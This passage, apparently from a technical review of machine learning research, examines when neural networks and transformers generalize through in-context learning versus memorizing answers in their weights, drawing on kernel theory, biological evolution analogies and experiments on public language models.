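$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right)$$

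The first two distances are from the model to each predictor, and the third is between the predictors. The relative distance is 0 if the model matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. Suppose the predictors are 8 units apart. If the model's distance from the generalizing predictor falls from 5 to 4 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 9 to 6, its relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The model has moved closer to both predictors, but it has moved closer to the memorizing one by a larger amount.

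The researchers saw this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks and concluded that any of their models would probably turn away from the generalizing predictor eventually. Their result is a fair objection to measuring only one distance. But 256 and 512 tasks are far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found even in their small transformer, where they had also seen models turn toward memorizing. The networks differed, so their thresholds may have too, but these runs don't show what happens with tens of thousands of tasks.

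The same experiments give another reason for caution. With a constant learning rate, some transformers stopped shifting toward the memorizing predictor before they matched it, although the formula predicts that they should match it. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs into agreement with the formula. But the improvement could disappear with longer training or a change in how long the learning rate took to rise at the start.

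The formula also sets no limit on what a network can store, so if memorizing has any loss advantage, the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty. Gibson and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their transformers would never switch to memorizing above roughly 7,000 Markov chains, because the networks lacked the capacity. They also estimated that, by the end of a very long run, a network would have memorized a smaller share of the chains once there were more than about 256. A network can therefore memorize some tasks and not others, which the formula doesn't capture because it gives the whole memorizing predictor a single weight.

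Whether generalization lasts probably depends on the network's size as well as the number of tasks. A network large enough to store every task may lose the general solution after very long training. For a smaller network, the general solution may remain the best one it can reach, however long it trains.

### Generalization as unfinished memorization

Turnbull and Simon explain the general solution as an early version of the memorized one. Their kernel machines build a prediction from polynomials, which are sums of products of the inputs and labels. They learn products of few factors first and products of many factors later, and this order produces three stages:

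1. The model learns the mean of the training tasks and applies it to every context.
2. It learns to combine each example's input and label with the new input, which lets it estimate almost any task.
3. It learns products that contain several labels, which pull its estimate toward the nearest training task.

The second stage works because multiplying each input by its label and adding up the results gives a rough estimate of the task. An input entry that strongly affects the label produces large products, while one that has no effect produces products that tend to cancel out. After this stage, the model's estimate of a task $\mathbf{w}$ is on average about

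$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}} + \frac{n}{n+d+1}\,(\mathbf{w} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}})$$

where $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ is the mean training task, $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The estimate starts at the mean training task and moves part of the way to the right one. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, it covers 64% of the distance. With 96 examples in 3 dimensions, it covers 96%. The second stage therefore comes close to the generalizing predictor only if the context is long enough.

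A kernel machine needs an enormous amount of data to reach the third stage, so Turnbull and Simon also trained two-layer networks with a frozen first layer. These networks approximate a kernel machine and can process far more contexts. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million contexts and rose again after about ten million, as the network learned the products that contain several labels.

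So the answer to the puzzle may be that generalization is a form of underfitting, in which the model has learned only the simple parts of the solution that training rewards. Raventós and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfection, a blurred memory that keeps every stored task but makes each less precise. A model in the second stage, by contrast, has barely begun to use the individual tasks.

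### How many tasks, or how Gaussian?

The second stage uses only the mean of the training tasks and their covariance, which describes how widely they spread in each direction and how their entries vary together. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, but a finite sample from it also has accidental irregularities. It may be lopsided (skewness) or have too many or too few extreme values (kurtosis). In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the model memorizes by learning these irregularities.

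The sample's irregularities shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve them. Task diversity would then help the model generalize because it makes the set of tasks more Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon even claim that generalization depends on how Gaussian the set is and not on the number of tasks.

One test of the idea used only four training tasks in three dimensions. The tasks had a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with a frozen first layer came close to perfect predictions on new tasks. After about 800 million contexts, it showed no sign of memorizing the four training tasks, though the theory predicts that it eventually would.

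They then trained ordinary 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions for 300,000 steps. The sets of tasks all had the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis.

| Set of 256 tasks | What happened on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random sample | The model approached the general solution, then memorized |
| Symmetric, with kurtosis reduced to 30% | It memorized later |
| Symmetric, with almost no kurtosis | It kept generalizing until training ended |

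Each symmetric set contains 128 tasks and their mirror images, so it has no skewness. The difference between these sets and the random sample could therefore come from skewness, kurtosis or both. Comparing the two symmetric sets with each other rules out skewness, and the result supports the theory. The mirror images should, if anything, have made these sets easier to memorize, since a model could store one task from each pair and reverse its sign.

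Every run used the same number of tasks, so the result shows that the number can't be the only thing that matters, but not that it is irrelevant. In an ordinary random sample, adding tasks shrinks the irregularities, and a network with limited capacity may be unable to store a large set of tasks, whatever the set's shape. The advantage of Gaussian tasks is specific to this setting, in which the new tasks come from a Gaussian distribution and the relationships are linear. Turnbull and Simon believe that general solutions are simplified versions of memorized ones in other settings too, but they haven't shown it.

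### Where the explanations differ

The theories of complexity and underfitting also apply to models without an induction head. In the urn task, general solutions appeared and faded in transformers with a single attention layer, which can't contain the usual two-layer induction head. The networks with a frozen first layer can't form one either.

But a simple competition between two predictors doesn't explain some findings about circuits. In the small Omniglot network, in-context learning (ICL) was easier to learn when the network could also use a competing hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). If ICL's simplicity were the whole explanation, removing CIWL shouldn't have slowed the learning of ICL.

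The order of training also matters, because ICL never appeared in that network if the hybrid had fully formed first. The loss-complexity formula accounts for how much training a model has had, but not for the order in which it learned its strategies or for chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers on the same 94 Markov chains from different starting weights, and some developed an induction head early while others never did.

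They explain the split as a race, much as Nguyen and Reddy do. The circuit that currently predicts better gets more influence and a larger share of the gradient, so a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have been better. This could partly explain why simple solutions win early, if they are also quicker to build. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* leaves open what inside the network produces the preference for simplicity.

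The explanations sometimes agree. In the small Omniglot network, ICL didn't fade when the context contained an exact copy of the query image. Under the loss-complexity formula, memorizing then has almost no loss advantage over ICL, so ICL takes extremely long to fade.

The kurtosis experiment is harder to reconcile with that formula, which doesn't obviously explain why the transformers memorized one set of tasks so much later than another. The generalizing predictor has the same average loss on every set with the same mean and covariance, and a list of 256 tasks takes up about as much space whatever its kurtosis. The theory of underfitting predicted the order correctly. File size may be a poor measure of how hard it is for gradient descent to build a memorized solution, and a better measure might make the two theories agree.

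### Wider networks

Width seems to have opposite effects on memorization in two sets of experiments. In the experiments behind the loss-complexity formula, transformers with wider MLP layers memorized more. The fitted exponent $\omega$ fell as the layers widened, so the penalty for complexity shrank. In the long Omniglot runs, wider embeddings made ICL fade more slowly.

These results concern different parts of the network, so both can be true. A wider MLP may mainly add room for stored answers, while wider embeddings give both strategies more room.

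However, wider embeddings don't always favor the general solution. In the small transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained, wider embeddings increased the number of tasks the model needed before it generalized. In the larger one, they made no difference. Gibson and colleagues found a similar effect in a reduced model of the circuit that recognizes Markov chains. The number of chains the model could usefully memorize grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identified the chain, until the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities.

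The difference may come partly from the tests. The standard Omniglot test uses new characters, for which the network has no stored label, so a network with enough capacity can memorize the old characters and still pass. In regression, the memorizing predictor also gives answers on new tasks, and they are usually wrong. Extra capacity for memorizing can therefore do more harm in regression than in the Omniglot test. Training one network design on both tasks, while varying the widths of the MLP layers and the embeddings separately, would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

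## Testing the evolutionary prediction in transformers

The fixity and reliability rule predicts that training should produce a network that learns from experience if the right answer keeps changing but can still be inferred from experience within one context. This prediction doesn't depend on the network's circuits. A direct test has to vary the two conditions separately. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) ran an early version of this test with recurrent networks that chose between a safe option and a risky one.

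### Agents that learn not to learn

In these experiments, an episode corresponds to a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusted the weights between episodes but not during them, so within an episode a network could adapt only through its running memory of its choices and rewards.

The safe option always paid 0. The risky option's average payoff stayed the same for a whole lifetime but differed between lifetimes, following a bell curve centered on −1. Single payoffs also varied around that average, so one try could mislead. A network could simply avoid the risky option, or it could try it $n$ times and then stay with whichever option looked better. Over a lifetime of $T$ choices, the second strategy earns on average

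$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the risky option's true average and $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimate after $n$ tries. The first term is the price of finding out, because each try loses 1 on average. The second is what the network can earn with the knowledge in the time it has left.

The formula is easy to work out if a single try reveals the true average exactly. The table shows how long a life must be in that case for learning to beat always playing safe.

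| Spread of the risky average (standard deviation) | Lifetimes in which the safe option is better | Choices needed for learning to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 237 |
| 1 | 84% | 14 |
| 2 | 69% | 4 |

The middle column is the fixity, $f$. When payoffs are noisy, a network needs more than one try, and so a longer lifetime. A choice may therefore be worth hardwiring either because the safe option is nearly always best or because learning takes so long that too little life remains to use the result. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hardwire some behaviors that would benefit from learning, because an animal could not learn them in time.

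The trained networks behaved much as the formula predicts. They explored in some conditions and never chose the risky option in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. With longer lifetimes, they explored in more conditions. In a second task, the networks searched a small maze for rewards. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places and a large one in any of 11. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward, while those trained with longer ones learned to search for the medium reward and then, with longer lifetimes still, for the large one. Networks trained with one lifetime length did worse when the researchers tested them with a shorter or longer one.

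Near the boundary, where learning was only slightly better than hardwired behavior, chance affected which strategy a network adopted. When the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights under these conditions, some explored and others never did. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. Averaging a few runs near such a boundary can therefore give a moderate amount of learning that no single network shows.

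### Drifting curves and changing labels

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) tested this prediction in transformers. Four-layer networks were trained for 50,000 steps on 128 sequences per step. All the sequences in a step shared the same right answers, just as a generation of animals shares one environment. Task stability, $\alpha$, determined how closely these answers resembled those of the previous step.

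In the first task, the right answers lie on a sine curve, $A\sin(x+\varphi)$. The network sees ten points on the curve and predicts its height at an eleventh position. To make the context less reliable, the researchers added random noise to the heights of the ten points, with a variance between 0 and 1.5. From one step to the next, the curve's height $A$ and phase $\varphi$ move a little toward newly drawn values:

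$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for either $A$ or the phase. New values of $A$ lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and new phases lie between 0 and $2\pi$. The curve is new at each step if $\alpha$ is 0 and never changes if $\alpha$ is 1.

The second task uses the 1,623 Omniglot characters, each with a label of 0 or 1. The context contains two labeled drawings, one of which shows the same character as the query. The label reliability, $\rho$, is the probability that a label in the context is correct, so it corresponds to $r$ in the biological rule. Between steps, each character keeps its label with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$. Labels are therefore redrawn at random at every step when $\alpha = 0$, and stay the same from one step to the next 95% of the time when $\alpha = 0.9$.

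To find out which source a network relied on, the researchers gave it noiseless contexts from a new curve or a new set of labels. They then compared its answer with the one that fits the context and the one that was currently right in training:

$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

$E_{\text{ICL}}$ is the network's squared error against the context's answer, and $E_{\text{IWL}}$ is its squared error against the training answer. Suppose the new curve's height at the query is 0.8, the training curve's is −0.2, and the network predicts 0.6. Then $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is 0.04, $E_{\text{IWL}}$ is 0.64, and the score is 0.94. A score near 1 means the network relies on the context, and a score near 0 means it relies on its weights.

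Each of the two tasks had 132 combinations of stability and reliability, and a further experiment used nine different numbers of characters. With three runs of each setting, the study has 819 training runs.

### What the networks relied on

On the sine curves, the networks relied less on the context as stability rose, and the score dropped steeply as $\alpha$ approached 1. Less noise in the examples raised the score, mostly at low and moderate stability. When the curve hardly changed, the networks relied on their weights even if the examples had little noise.

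The change was more abrupt in the Omniglot results. Up to a stability of about 0.95, the score depended mainly on how reliable the labels in the context were. At $\alpha = 1$, where no label ever changed, the score collapsed unless the labels in the context were always correct, in which case networks could keep relying on them.

The overall pattern agrees with the biological theory, except when $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 1. In that case, only the costs of the two strategies can determine which one is favored.

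However, the effect of label reliability is partly built into the score. If labels change completely at every step, the weights contain nothing useful, and the best a network can do is give the context's label a probability of $\rho$. With errors averaged over many queries, such a network scores 0.58 when $\rho$ is 0.6, 0.80 when $\rho$ is 0.8, and 0.97 when $\rho$ is 0.95. All three networks rely on the context alone and differ only in their confidence. At low stability, a higher score can therefore reflect more confidence in the context's label rather than greater reliance on context over weights. A test that counts which of two conflicting labels the network outputs would avoid this problem.

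### Why storage wins only near perfect stability

The stability in the Omniglot task describes change from one step to the next, but a network is not trained to label every character at every step. With 128 queries per step and 1,623 characters, each character is the query about once every 13 steps. Only the query's label enters the loss, so the weights can learn a character's label only that often. Ku and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their settings.

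The correlation between a character's label and its label $g$ steps later is $\alpha^g$. By the character's next query, the correlation is about 0.52 for a stability of 0.95 and 0.88 for a stability of 0.99. The next table converts these correlations into the chance that a label is unchanged. The last column covers 100 queries of the same character, or about 1,270 steps, because gradient descent usually needs many examples to store an answer.

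| Stability, $\alpha$ | Same label after one typical gap | Same label after 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A 50% chance means the old label gives no information. The gaps between queries vary, and averaging over them raises the correlation for 0.95 to 0.59 but hardly changes it for 0.99.

At a stability of 0.95, even a network that memorized each label instantly would be right only about three times in four. If storage takes around 100 queries, the network does no better than chance even at a stability of 0.99. This may explain why in-weights learning (IWL) took over only when labels almost never changed. Fixity in the biological rule has to be measured over the time that storage takes, and most of these environments were unstable by that measure.

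The training schedule could have sharpened the edge further, because the researchers lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after the first 1,000 steps. If it ended near zero, as in most such schedules, it was below 1% of its peak for the last 2,500 steps. With $\alpha = 0.999$, the correlation between labels at the start and end of that period is only 0.08. The weights would still contain the old labels, while the network's answers are scored against the current ones. If these explanations are right, the edge should move to lower stability in runs with a constant learning rate or with more queries per step.

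### Steadier curves are also more alike

The rule for updating the sine curves has a side effect. Each step averages the old curve's numbers with new ones, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. If $V_0$ is the variance of newly drawn values, the long-run variance $V$ has to satisfy

$$V = \alpha^2 V + (1-\alpha)^2 V_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,V_0$$

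At a stability of 0.8, the variance is one ninth of what it is at 0. Ku and colleagues note that the rule pulls the curves toward the center of their range, but they don't mention that the pull gets stronger relative to the spread as stability rises. The curves' phases gather around $\pi$, so the curves gather around $-\sin x$.

A network can exploit this without following any change. The table gives the average squared error of the best single curve a network could store and use for every context.

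| Stability, $\alpha$ | Variance compared with $\alpha = 0$ | Error of the best single curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1/9 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 1/39 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 1/199 | 0.01 |

Fitting a sine curve to ten noisy points gives an error of roughly a fifth of the noise variance, or about 0.2 when the variance is 1. So at a stability of 0.8, the stored curve already has a lower error than one fitted only to the context.

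Higher stability therefore makes each curve last longer and also narrows the range of curves the network sees over the whole of training. Raventós and colleagues showed in regression that low task diversity favors memorizing even when the tasks do not drift. Either change could have caused the decline in the score on the sine task.

The test makes this harder to work out because it draws new curves from the full range, and a network trained at high stability has rarely or never seen most of them. The network might have learned to fit curves near $-\sin x$ from context but still do badly on the rest, which would lower its score even if it weren't relying on a stored answer.

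A simple remedy would be to keep the current curve with probability $\alpha$ at each step and otherwise draw an entirely new one. Changing $\alpha$ would then change stability without changing the long-run range of curves. The Omniglot task already has this property, since each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every stability below 1. Its results are therefore better evidence for an effect of stability itself.

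### The cheaper strategy first

The biological rule concerns only which strategy should win in the end. The order in which the networks adopted the strategies differed between the tasks. On Omniglot with labels that never changed, networks first relied on the context and later on their weights. On the sine curves with a stability of 0.8, they came to rely more on the context during training, especially when the examples had little noise.

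Ku and colleagues explain both orders by how hard each strategy is to learn. A network first adopts the easier one, even if the other is better in the long run. Memorizing 1,623 labels takes longer than learning to compare two drawings with a third. On the sine task, a single curve is easier to learn than a procedure for fitting curves. This fits the calculation above, in which the best single curve at a stability of 0.8 removes about two thirds of the squared error from always answering 0. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines also began by learning the average task.

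To measure the cost, the researchers used prequential codelength, which adds up a learner's loss on each new example before it trains on that example:

$$\text{Cost} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x_t;\, \theta_{t-1})$$

$\theta_{t-1}$ is the weights after training on all earlier examples. A strategy that takes a long time to learn accumulates a high total loss, even if it ends up perfect. By this measure, in-context learning (ICL) has a lower total loss on Omniglot, and in-weights learning (IWL) has a lower total loss on the sine curves.

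Cumulative loss and final accuracy can favor different strategies. In an invented example, a lookup circuit has a loss of 0.69 for 2,000 steps and 0.05 from then on, while memorizing has a loss of 0.69 for 6,000 steps and 0 afterward. Counting one example per step, the cumulative loss after 10,000 steps is 1,780 for the lookup circuit and 4,140 for memorizing. Memorizing has the lower total only after 57,200 steps, so the comparison depends on when the count stops.

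It also nearly restates what it should explain, because a strategy that quickly lowers the loss has a low codelength almost by definition. Better evidence comes from changing how hard a strategy is to learn and observing whether the order changes. Ku and colleagues did this by reducing the number of Omniglot characters in steps from 1,623 to 100, while keeping stability at 0.999 and label reliability at 0.95. With 100 characters, the order reversed, and the networks relied on their weights first and shifted toward the context later.

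This supports the role of the difficulty of learning the labels, but with fewer characters, the model also practices each one more often. With 100 characters, each is the query more than once per step on average, so 100 queries of the same character take about 78 steps. The chance that its label stays the same over those 100 queries is 96%, compared with 64% over 100 queries with the full set. The smaller set therefore makes stored labels more accurate as well as easier to learn.

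The later shift toward the context is more puzzling, because the context is right 95% of the time and a stored label could be right more often. ICL may take longer to develop, as the researchers propose. But the falling learning rate would also make the weights slower to follow changes, so the context would become the more reliable source. Here too, training with a constant learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

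A learner may acquire two strategies rather than only the one with the lower cost. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) models a learner that can either store the order of a set of items or infer it from statements in the context. The higher a strategy's cost relative to the other's, the less fully the learner acquires it. With the published settings, the learner acquires both strategies almost fully when their costs are equal, and its accuracy is 98% on the test designed for each. If one strategy's cost is double the other's, accuracy on the test for that strategy falls to 61%. More varied orders raise the cost of storage, so as variety increases, the learner moves from storing to inferring and does both over a range in between.

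### Fixity, reliability and the earlier data experiments

Most of the properties that Chan and colleagues varied in their 2022 experiments affect variables in the biological rule, though the experiments were not designed to test it. The table shows how each property affects $f$, the chance that the answer favored in past training is still correct, and $r$, the chance that the context points to the correct answer.

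| Property of the data | Fixity, $f$ | Reliability, $r$ | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Unchanged | Higher | None needed |
| More and rarer characters | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Each label takes longer to store |
| Several labels per character, constant within a context | Lower | Unchanged | None needed |
| Zipf exponent of 1 | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Common labels are quick to store, rare ones slow |

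The effects of bursts and shifting labels fit the rule. If nine sequences in ten are bursty, a network that looks up labels in the context can be right about 90% of the time. Rare characters and Zipfian skew had strong effects too, yet they barely change either number in the rule. The rule assumes that the inborn response already exists, but a network that has rarely seen a character hasn't stored its label yet.

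The theory in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* fills this gap. Chan and colleagues, a group led by Bryan Chan rather than Stephanie Chan, describe a model that chooses between a stored and an in-context prediction separately for each input, according to which has the lower expected error. After $N_x$ examples of an item with $C$ possible labels, the stored prediction's excess loss is about

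$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\log N_x}{N_x}$$

The in-weights prediction's loss shrinks toward zero as the item recurs, but the in-context prediction's loss has a lower limit above zero because some attention always goes to irrelevant labels.

That limit is about 0.19 with ten possible labels, eight context examples (three of them relevant), and the researchers' illustrative settings. The stored prediction reaches the same loss after around 110 examples. In a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 and 12,800 characters, the most common character would reach that number within about 1,100 sequences, while the thousandth most common would need over a million. The same network could therefore use its weights for some characters and the context for others, as the 2022 networks did.

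Covering all four properties requires a third quantity besides fixity and reliability, the amount of training it takes to store an answer. Dridi and Lehmann similarly extended the biological theory by limiting how many responses an animal can store.

### Is the fade a form of genetic assimilation?

Ku and colleagues compare the fading of ICL to genetic assimilation, as in Waddington's heat-shocked flies. In both cases, a response that once depended on a signal later appears without it.

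The comparison is closer for the outcome than for the process. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that their network ended up with context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which needs the correct label to appear somewhere in the context. The association had moved into the weights, but the response still depended on that label, whereas Waddington's final stocks showed the trait without heat. The preference score was not designed to distinguish CIWL from pure recall, so it can't show how far the Omniglot networks in Ku and colleagues' runs had moved toward pure recall.

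The causes also differ. Heat exposed hidden genetic differences, which let Waddington select on them. Answering correctly from context has nearly the opposite effect in a network, because it weakens the gradient toward memorizing, much as learning can hide genetic differences from selection. The small network could also reach CIWL without first going through ICL.

Ku and colleagues say assimilation happens when a changeable environment that favored plasticity becomes stable. None of their runs includes such a change, since each keeps the same stability throughout. A closer test would train a network on changing labels until it relied on the context, then hold the labels constant and measure how quickly it came to rely on its weights instead. Resuming the label changes would show whether the lookup circuit had survived.

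On the sine curves, the shift runs in the opposite order, from weights to context, and has no counterpart in assimilation. Ku and colleagues compare it to an organism that first evolves a basic workable trait and later a more flexible one. The two comparisons together fit either order, so they don't predict which one a new task will produce, and how hard each strategy is to learn is a better predictor.

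### Where the analogy fails

Networks that kept relying on perfectly reliable labels in an unchanging world seem to contradict the biological expectation that plasticity disappears when it is not needed. Ku and colleagues attribute this expectation to the fitness that organisms lose by maintaining plasticity. If maintaining plasticity does not reduce fitness, biological theory does not predict that plasticity will disappear either.

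In *The forces at hand*, Le (2026) proves that in a static environment, once the wrong alleles are gone, selection never favors leaving another switch to learning, and is neutral only if every guess is right. The proof is for an extended version of Hinton and Nowlan's model, in which animals can also use information from the previous generation when they guess. With 1,000 guesses and a coin toss for each switch, an animal that leaves six switches to learning instead of five loses 0.6 points of fitness out of about 19. If each guess is right 90% of the time, it loses less than 0.004 points. If every guess is right, it loses nothing, and chance alone decides whether the ability to learn persists.

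Le also warns that researchers can't tell from the plasticity left at the end of a simulation whether selection favored it or failed to remove it. The same applies to a high preference score at the end of training. To tell the difference in a transformer, researchers would have to measure whether further updates strengthen the lookup circuit, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

Training may also have ended before ICL could fade. Ku and colleagues trained their networks for 50,000 steps, or 6.4 million sequences. In Singh and colleagues' small network, ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, so a run of 6.4 million would have ended during the transition. Kapl and colleagues trained networks with fixed labels, and with the answer in every context, for 40 million steps of 32 sequences. ICL rose early and then gradually declined, even without weight decay. Those runs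 used 200 times as many sequences as Ku and colleagues' runs, so it is hard to treat ICL's persistence in the shorter runs as permanent. However, two-way labels are easier to memorize than hundreds of different ones, so the timescales may not carry over.

An animal has to spend energy maintaining a brain that can learn, whereas an ordinary transformer performs the same attention operations whether or not it uses them to look up a label. The nearest equivalents to this upkeep in a transformer are competition for space in the network and weight decay. Biologists can usually assume that upkeep counts against learning, but weight decay can count against either learning or hardwired behavior.

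The transformers in these experiments also never had to risk a bad outcome or give up a safe payoff to find out which answer was right, because the labeled examples were already in the context. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did have to make such sacrifices, and whether learning was worthwhile depended on how long they lived. In the transformer experiments, the number of examples was always ten or two. Varying this number would test a part of the biological theory that this design leaves out.

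Finally, gradient descent receives far more information than natural selection. An animal's number of offspring is a single result for its whole genome, so selection takes many generations to separate the genes that contributed from those that didn't. At each training step, the gradient measures how changing each weight would affect the loss. This difference matters especially for the Baldwin effect, because learning helped Hinton and Nowlan's animals by creating a fitness slope where there was none, while a network learning to label characters usually has a slope to follow from the start. Ku and colleagues leave open whether early ICL speeds up the later storage of answers in the weights. Testing this would require comparing networks that differ only in whether they could use the context first.

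## What happens in language models trained on real text

Researchers know of no large production model that has lost in-context learning (ICL) through long training. The evidence comes mostly from models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish them. In the models that researchers can examine, long training changes when a model relies on its context, and one narrow kind of ICL disappears early. Other kinds last, and some are still improving after trillions of tokens.

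### Invented biographies

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. During training, the researchers tested whether the model could recall these facts unaided, whether it could find facts in a text about people it had never seen, and which answer it gave when a text contradicted what it had learned.

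When every document had only one paragraph about a person, the model memorized facts but didn't learn to use the context. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, the model developed both abilities, starting with in-context learning. The model has to rely on its weights the first time a fact appears in a document, but it can use the earlier paragraph when the fact appears again.

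When the documents were consistent, the model followed the context whenever it conflicted with memory, even though it gave the correct facts a probability of 0.998 without a context. Fixity and reliability are both 1 here, as they were when Ku and colleagues' networks kept relying on their context. The researchers then changed 1% of the facts in the first paragraph about each person and left the later paragraph unchanged. Copying could now be right only 99% of the time, while a memorized fact could always be right. The model gradually came to rely more on its weights than on the context, as the fixity and reliability rule predicts when $f$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.99.

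It also became worse at answering questions from texts about unknown people. In these tests, its attention shifted from the answer in the text to the person's name in the question, as if it were recalling the person from training. Training on a Zipfian distribution of people prevented much of this loss. The table shows accuracy on unknown people at the end of training.

| Facts changed | All people equally common | Zipf exponent of 1 |
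|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With the skewed data, the model came to rely mainly on its weights for the most common 5% of people but continued to rely mainly on the context for the rarest 5%. With less skew (a Zipf exponent of 0.5), ICL still declined, and with more (an exponent of 2), the model failed to develop reliable recall. These runs covered only about a billion tokens, so they can't show whether a skewed distribution preserves ICL indefinitely or just slows its decline.

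### A change of preference

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public checkpoints. They asked the models for the capitals of real countries and of 100 invented countries, whose capitals appeared only in the prompt. Pythia learned to use the prompt before it could reliably recall real capitals, and it stayed good at naming the invented capitals for the rest of training. But when the prompt gave a false capital for a real country, Pythia answered from the prompt early in training and from memory later. The largest models favored memory most strongly by the end of training.

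Pythia's preference therefore changed, but it kept the ability to learn in context. On a test that uses only familiar facts, this change could look like a loss of in-context learning (ICL).

Later training can reverse a model's preference for remembered facts over those in its prompt. Kim and colleagues gave two models instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and suitable responses. When the prompt and the model's memory disagreed about a capital, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered capital 87% of the time and the prompt's capital 5% of the time before tuning, and 18% and 78% afterward. OLMo-7B changed in the same direction, from 55% and 39% to 21% and 72%. How readily a finished chatbot follows its prompt is therefore poor evidence of how pretraining, the long first stage on general text, affected it.

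Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports a result from real models that fits the biological theory badly. Altered contexts swayed models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that change over time or depend on a point of view. If low fixity favors learning, models should rely on context more for facts that change. Texts about changing facts may also be out of date more often, which would lower $r$ along with $f$, but that is only a guess.

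### When the context makes memory unnecessary

A model can store less when its context is always helpful. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents. In one condition, all eight supported the correct answer. In another, they came from questions in a different field and were no help. They then tested the models on new questions with helpful documents, with no documents, and with documents that supported a wrong answer.

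The next table gives average accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell is for training with irrelevant documents, and the second is for training with relevant ones.

| Weights in the model | Helpful context | No context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
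| 8 billion | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

The relevant documents always pointed to the right answer in training, so nothing in training taught the models when to ignore them. At every model size, training with relevant documents lowered accuracy less when the models were tested without context than when they were tested with misleading context, and for the 8-billion-parameter model the drop without context could be due to chance. But without context, the largest model answered fewer questions correctly after training with relevant documents (58.4%) than before fine-tuning (63.5%).

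The researchers also fine-tuned the three smallest models with either the attention layers or the MLP layers frozen. Training only the attention layers gave better results with helpful documents and worse results with misleading ones. This agrees with evidence from small networks that MLP layers store much of what a network memorizes.

Training with more examples in each context doesn't always make a model depend on them more. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny transformers on four kinds of puzzle, varying the number of solved examples in each context. Models trained with more examples depended on them more heavily for operations on bits and on strings of letters. The number of examples made no difference for single-digit arithmetic and little difference for a simple cipher.

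Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on four passes through 2.5 billion tokens of books, for a total of 10 billion tokens. They varied the window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, from 512 to 32,768. At every model size, accuracy on question-answering and language-understanding benchmarks peaked with a window of about 2,048 tokens, while the models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192. The researchers conclude that models with longer windows can look up more and therefore store less.

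The models' practice with short texts could also explain these peaks. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens. In a window of 2,048 tokens, about 3% of the predictions have fewer than 65 tokens before them, but in a window of 32,768 only 0.2% do, so a model trained with the long window gets far less practice at the kind of prediction the test requires. The best window also grew with the length of the test texts. It was 512 tokens for a set averaging 28 tokens, 2,048 for one averaging 88, and 8,192 for one averaging 504. Uzunoglu and colleagues accept that test length may partly determine the best window. Their fine-tuning results are better evidence that helpful contexts weaken memory, because every fine-tuning condition used eight documents.

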